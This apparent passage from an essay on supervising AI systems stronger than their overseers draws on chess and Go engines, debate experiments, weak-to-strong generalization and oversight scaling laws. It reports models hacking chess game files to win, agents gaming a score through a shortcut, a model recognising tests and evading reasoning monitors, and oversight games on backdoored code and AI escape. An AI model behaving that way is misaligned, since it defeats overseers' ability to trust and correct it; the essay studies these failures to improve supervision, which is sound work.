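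*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to language models. A user accepts the model's answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through, so how persuasive the model sounds doesn't affect whether the answer is accepted. Such checks are hard to find for ordinary questions, and adding more of them may help little if the same error can get past them all.

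### The case for trusting a long record

Chess professionals rely every day on engine advice they can't predict. One view is that this is reasonable, because engines have decades of good results behind them, and that people can supervise other AI systems in the same way. A patient can likewise trust a surgeon with a good record without being able to predict each incision.

Supervisors can also use a record to quantify that trust. If a system completes n independent tasks without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 successful tasks, that limit is about one failure in 1,000. They can weigh the limit against how bad a failure would be when deciding whether to rely on the system.

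Requiring people to predict a stronger system's outputs would also defeat the purpose of using it. Unless the task has a reliable check, they would have to reject the outputs that go beyond what they could have produced themselves. Even after studying AlphaZero's choices, four elite grandmasters matched it on only 47% of new puzzles. A player who followed AlphaZero's advice only when they could predict it would lose much of the benefit.

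The weak point of this position is its assumption of independence. The 3/n rule assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. KataGo had an excellent record in ordinary games, but that record was almost no help in predicting how it would play when an opponent deliberately built rings of stones.

### The case that trust depends on knowing the goal

*Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky's Arbital article on stronger agents, argues instead that Deep Blue's programmers could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves because they knew it would try to win.

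Observers know a chess engine's goal because the rules define winning and developers build the engine to pursue it. If they didn't know a system's goal, they could be confident only that a strong system would achieve it. More strength would be worse for the user if that goal differed from the user's.

A good record may not distinguish a reliable system from one that fails only when the stakes are high. Suppose one chess engine in 100 plays to win in practice games but to lose in important ones. If a player picks an engine at random and watches it play 1,000 flawless practice games, the chance that it is the bad one is still 1%, because both kinds play the same way in practice. A player who applied the 3/n rule to those games would be almost certain that the engine fails in fewer than 1% of all games, including important ones.

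Unlike this invented engine, real systems often show their faults in ordinary use, as defenders of the long record can point out. This is most common when failures are frequent and do little harm, so that people can find them early. A record is much weaker evidence about rare situations in which a system could gain something by acting differently, because the record doesn't include them.

Developers can't remove this problem just by giving the system a precise target. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which AI agents were asked to find better ways of training a model to judge answers, and were scored on the results. On the mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. By choosing that answer, they could raise the score without improving the training. A chess engine has no similar shortcut,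 because any way of reaching checkmate wins the game.

### Where the game analogy breaks down

The rules of a game limit what an engine can do. Yudkowsky observes that a novice can't imagine all the strategies of a strong chess program, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. Some language models, however, have interfered with the game itself. Fortune (2025) describes a Palisade Research study in which models played chess against Stockfish with access to a computer's command line. Several cheated by using Stockfish to find moves or by overwriting the game's files.

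*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, when told to win against a chess engine, often hacked the game without prompting, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. One objection is that the instructions were ambiguous, since a model with a command line and an order to win might think hacking was allowed. That objection concerns whether the models misbehaved, but the ambiguity also matters for predicting them, because a chess engine can choose only legal moves, while these models had to interpret what they were allowed to do.

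Players also get feedback quickly. A Go professional can review a hundred decisions in an evening, while someone supervising medical research might wait years to learn whether one recommendation was good. But most of the professional's feedback comes from the engine, so it is not independent.

Although game engines set traps for opponents, the evaluations they show to people studying them are their actual ones. This was true even when KataGo showed a 99% chance of winning with a doomed ring of stones on the board. Supervisors may not be able to assume that a language model's output reflects its actual assessment in the same way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading programs that monitor its reasoning.

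A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But if a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, the tests will show misbehaviour in only 1% of cases. More tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

Anyone can keep an old version of Stockfish and study it for ten years, but developers replace leading language models within months, and users of an online service usually can't keep the old one. They can keep models with downloadable weights, but they give up later improvements if they stay with one. The experiments with the adviser Marvin showed that knowing an old version's mistakes can do harm after an update.

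All these differences make it harder to learn to predict language models than game engines. If experts learned mostly local heuristics even with game engines, supervisors should not expect daily use alone to give them a reliable mental model of an AI system.

But the analogy with games can make supervision look harder than it is. Language models can answer questions and explain their work in words, although the explanations may be wrong. A supervisor can break a task into smaller parts, refuse a risky one or ask for a version that is easier to check, while a chess player has to respond to whatever position is on the board. Game professionals studied engines to beat other people, and almost nobody trained them to forecast an engine's failures. Such training might have worked better than ordinary exposure.

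### Advice from honest and dishonest chess players

Volunteers on an online forum ran an experiment called "deception chess", in which a weak player faces a computer and consults three stronger players. One adviser wants the weak player to win, and the other two secretly want them to lose. According to *AI debate*, a related challenge for readers, the aim was to test how easily someone with a better understanding can fool someone with less.

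In the first game, the advised player won but afterwards gave a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. The honest adviser had recommended a queen move that would have been a mistake, and a dishonest adviser had argued against it. Later the player rejected the honest adviser's plan to reach a winning endgame because it involved a suspicious-looking sacrifice. The dishonest advisers had mostly suggested good moves early on to gain trust.

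The advised player in the second game was new to chess, and the advisers were much stronger. Short of time, the player followed a dishonest adviser and captured a piece, although the honest one called the capture a terrible blunder. The player soon lost the game but judged the advisers well. The player was sure that one of them had lied and, after learning there were two liars, named the other with 90% confidence.

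Together, the two players show that identifying a dishonest adviser and making good decisions are separate skills. Two games are too few to show how often players do either. Confusion about chess notation and a shortage of time also affected the second game.

The difference in skill probably mattered too. The advisers in the second game could rarely discuss more than a move or two with a beginner, so they relied on general principles instead. Both sides could find a principle to support their advice, and the beginner couldn't tell which one applied. A better experiment would use hundreds of single positions in which strong players agree on the best move. This would take less time per decision and prevent the player from learning whom to trust by seeing how earlier advice turned out.

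### Engines designed for weaker partners

Hamade and colleagues tried to build engines that a weaker player could work with, instead of teaching the weaker player to understand an engine. For the weaker player, they used Maia, the network that imitates human players, at the level of an amateur rated 1100.

They used two formats. In the first, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, without consultation. In the second, known as hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece, he often picks a slightly worse option that suits his partner better.

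Before each move, one of the new engines considered all four ways the next two coin tosses could fall and chose the move with the best average result. Paired with Maia, it scored 66.5% against Leela and an identical Maia, but only 14% against Leela when neither had a partner. Another engine, which added search to Maia, scored about 60% in hand and brain but 0.5% when it played Leela without partners.

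Hamade and colleagues also measured how much winning probability each move lost. In the coin-toss games, the first engine lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, compared with Leela's 1.16. But its partner lost only 3.37, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. The engine gave up a little accuracy to reach positions in which its partner made smaller mistakes.

Some of this difference came from traps that the engine set for the weak player on the other team, so the scores overstate how much it helped its own partner. It still helped, which suggests that developers can make a strong system easier to take over from if they accept some loss of strength. A self-driving car that may have to hand control to a driver is a similar case.

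The benefit depended on designing the engine for a known partner. With 23 networks that each imitated a particular human player, the engine's median score fell to 53.3%. Engines designed for Maia lost when their partner was a weakened Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia but played in a different style. A system that suits one supervisor may therefore not suit another of equal skill, though Hamade and colleagues didn't test any human partners.

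### Training strong models with weak labels

Researchers have also studied how much a weak supervisor can teach a strong system. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers at OpenAI used a small language model as the supervisor. The small model labeled examples, sometimes wrongly, and a large model trained on those labels. The researchers hoped the large model would learn the intended task, which it might already partly understand, without copying the small model's mistakes.

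Researchers measure success as the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on the supervisor's labels 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the first student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the second student. The supervisor doesn't have to predict any of the first student's answers.

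*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how well a strong student model can learn from a weaker supervisor. The student's errors depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and a student trained for too long learns the supervisor's mistakes. Better forecasts by the supervisor could therefore help even when the student is much stronger.

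Wen and colleagues recently had AI agents work on the problem. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task of choosing the better chatbot reply. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' best methods also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another failed on coding.

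The student in these tests was a small model. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. A more basic limit is that the agents could improve their methods because a computer scored each attempt against correct labels. People who supervise a superhuman system at a task without known answers can't calculate the gap, so they can't tell whether a method has recovered 23% of it or 97%.

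### Ratings for overseers

Game ratings offer a way to estimate how much stronger a system can be than its overseer before supervision fails. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models supervision as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it. Language models played both sides, and each model got one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers then compared both ratings with a rating of the model's general ability.

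Skill at a game is expected to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise, and finally level off. A simple counting game shows why it levels off. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player wins by leaving the opponent on 1, 6, 11 or 16, and once they know this, being more intelligent doesn't help. If skill at a supervision task levels off in the same way, a modest overseer may be able to compete with a much stronger system.

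Supervision can also work in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the game favours overseers by 400 points between models of equal general ability, and extra ability helps both sides equally. An overseer then has a 50% chance of winning against a system 400 points stronger. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and wins 76% of the time, so the chance of winning both steps is 58%. With two evenly spaced intermediate models, the chance of winning all three steps is 56%, because the smaller gaps don't make up for the additional step.

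Engels and colleagues estimated the best achievable success rate in four games when the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
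| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is much higher than the others', but it is barely above the 50% an overseer would get by guessing. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in the researchers' main debate test, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

Stronger models won the code game more often mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those by weaker models, so the result is less alarming than the win rates alone suggest. In all four games, the models were following instructions to deceive in simplified settings, so the percentages are not forecasts for real systems.

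### When a critic helps the judge

In later experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not clearly change when participants could instead question a single model arguing for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

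A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on two-option questions is still a poor supervisor. Carro and colleagues got 65.3% by taking a weighted vote of several people. They also asked some participants a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that people had learned something they could apply more widely.

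Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written.

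Where criticism helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique was about as useful as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all the judges were AI systems. But the explanation fits the second deception chess game, in which the beginner heard the correct criticism but had no time to check it.

Formal checks can reduce the judge's burden further. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether small models could detect deception by larger ones. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the deceiving model grew. In the paper's method, the judge only extracts simple facts from a record of the larger model's actions, and a logic program checks whether those facts are consistent with the requirements. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters could oversee one with 72 billion more accurately than any of the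 ordinary judges could. The method still depends on the judge extracting the facts correctly and on people specifying the right requirements.

### Practices for supervisors

Supervisors can test whether experience has taught them anything by writing down forecasts before they see the system's output. A useful forecast includes the probability that the output will be acceptable and the most likely problem with it. Once the correct answers are known, supervisors can calculate a Brier score for the probabilities, where lower is better.

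A supervisor's Brier score should be compared with the score from always forecasting the system's average success rate. If a system succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, always forecasting 90% gives a score of 0.09. Suppose a supervisor instead forecasts 98% on 80 tasks, of which 79 succeed, and 60% on the other 20, of which 11 succeed. This gives a lower score of 0.06, so the supervisor has some idea of which tasks the system will fail. A supervisor who can't score below 0.09 knows only how reliable the system is on average, and has little basis for choosing which outputs to inspect.

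Some of the tasks should be unlike those the supervisor and the system have seen before. *SpecBench* (2026) found that weak and strong coding agents alike passed almost all the tests they could see. The differences between them appeared only on hidden tests, where even the strongest agents did somewhat worse. Unfamiliar tasks can also reveal whether supervisors' forecasts rest on a predictive model or on heuristics for familiar cases. Supervisors should score these tasks separately, because many correct forecasts on routine tasks can hide a complete failure to predict the unusual ones.

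After an update, the supervisor can run the new version on a fixed set of old tasks and look for new failures. These failures can go unnoticed in an overall success rate. If the update has broken 5% of tasks, a random set of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one broken task. If it has broken 1%, the same chance requires 299 tasks. The supervisor should also make fresh forecasts for the new version before relying on habits formed with the old one, and keep some tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

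Random tasks will rarely include the most unusual failures, so people have to look for them deliberately. In Go, professionals did not publish the weakness that an adversarial program found, despite five years of daily study. An organisation can give a few people the time and access to try to make a system fail, and reward them for succeeding. They can start with problems whose answers they know from another source, as researchers did when testing KataGo on endgames that another program could solve perfectly.

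The supervisor can be tested in the same way. Elasky and colleagues propose testing, before anyone relies on a critic, whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. An organisation can do this with human judges by mixing outputs that contain known errors into their ordinary work. Some should come with a correct criticism, some with a false one and some with none. The share of errors that judges catch in each group shows whether they are checking the work or just following the critic.
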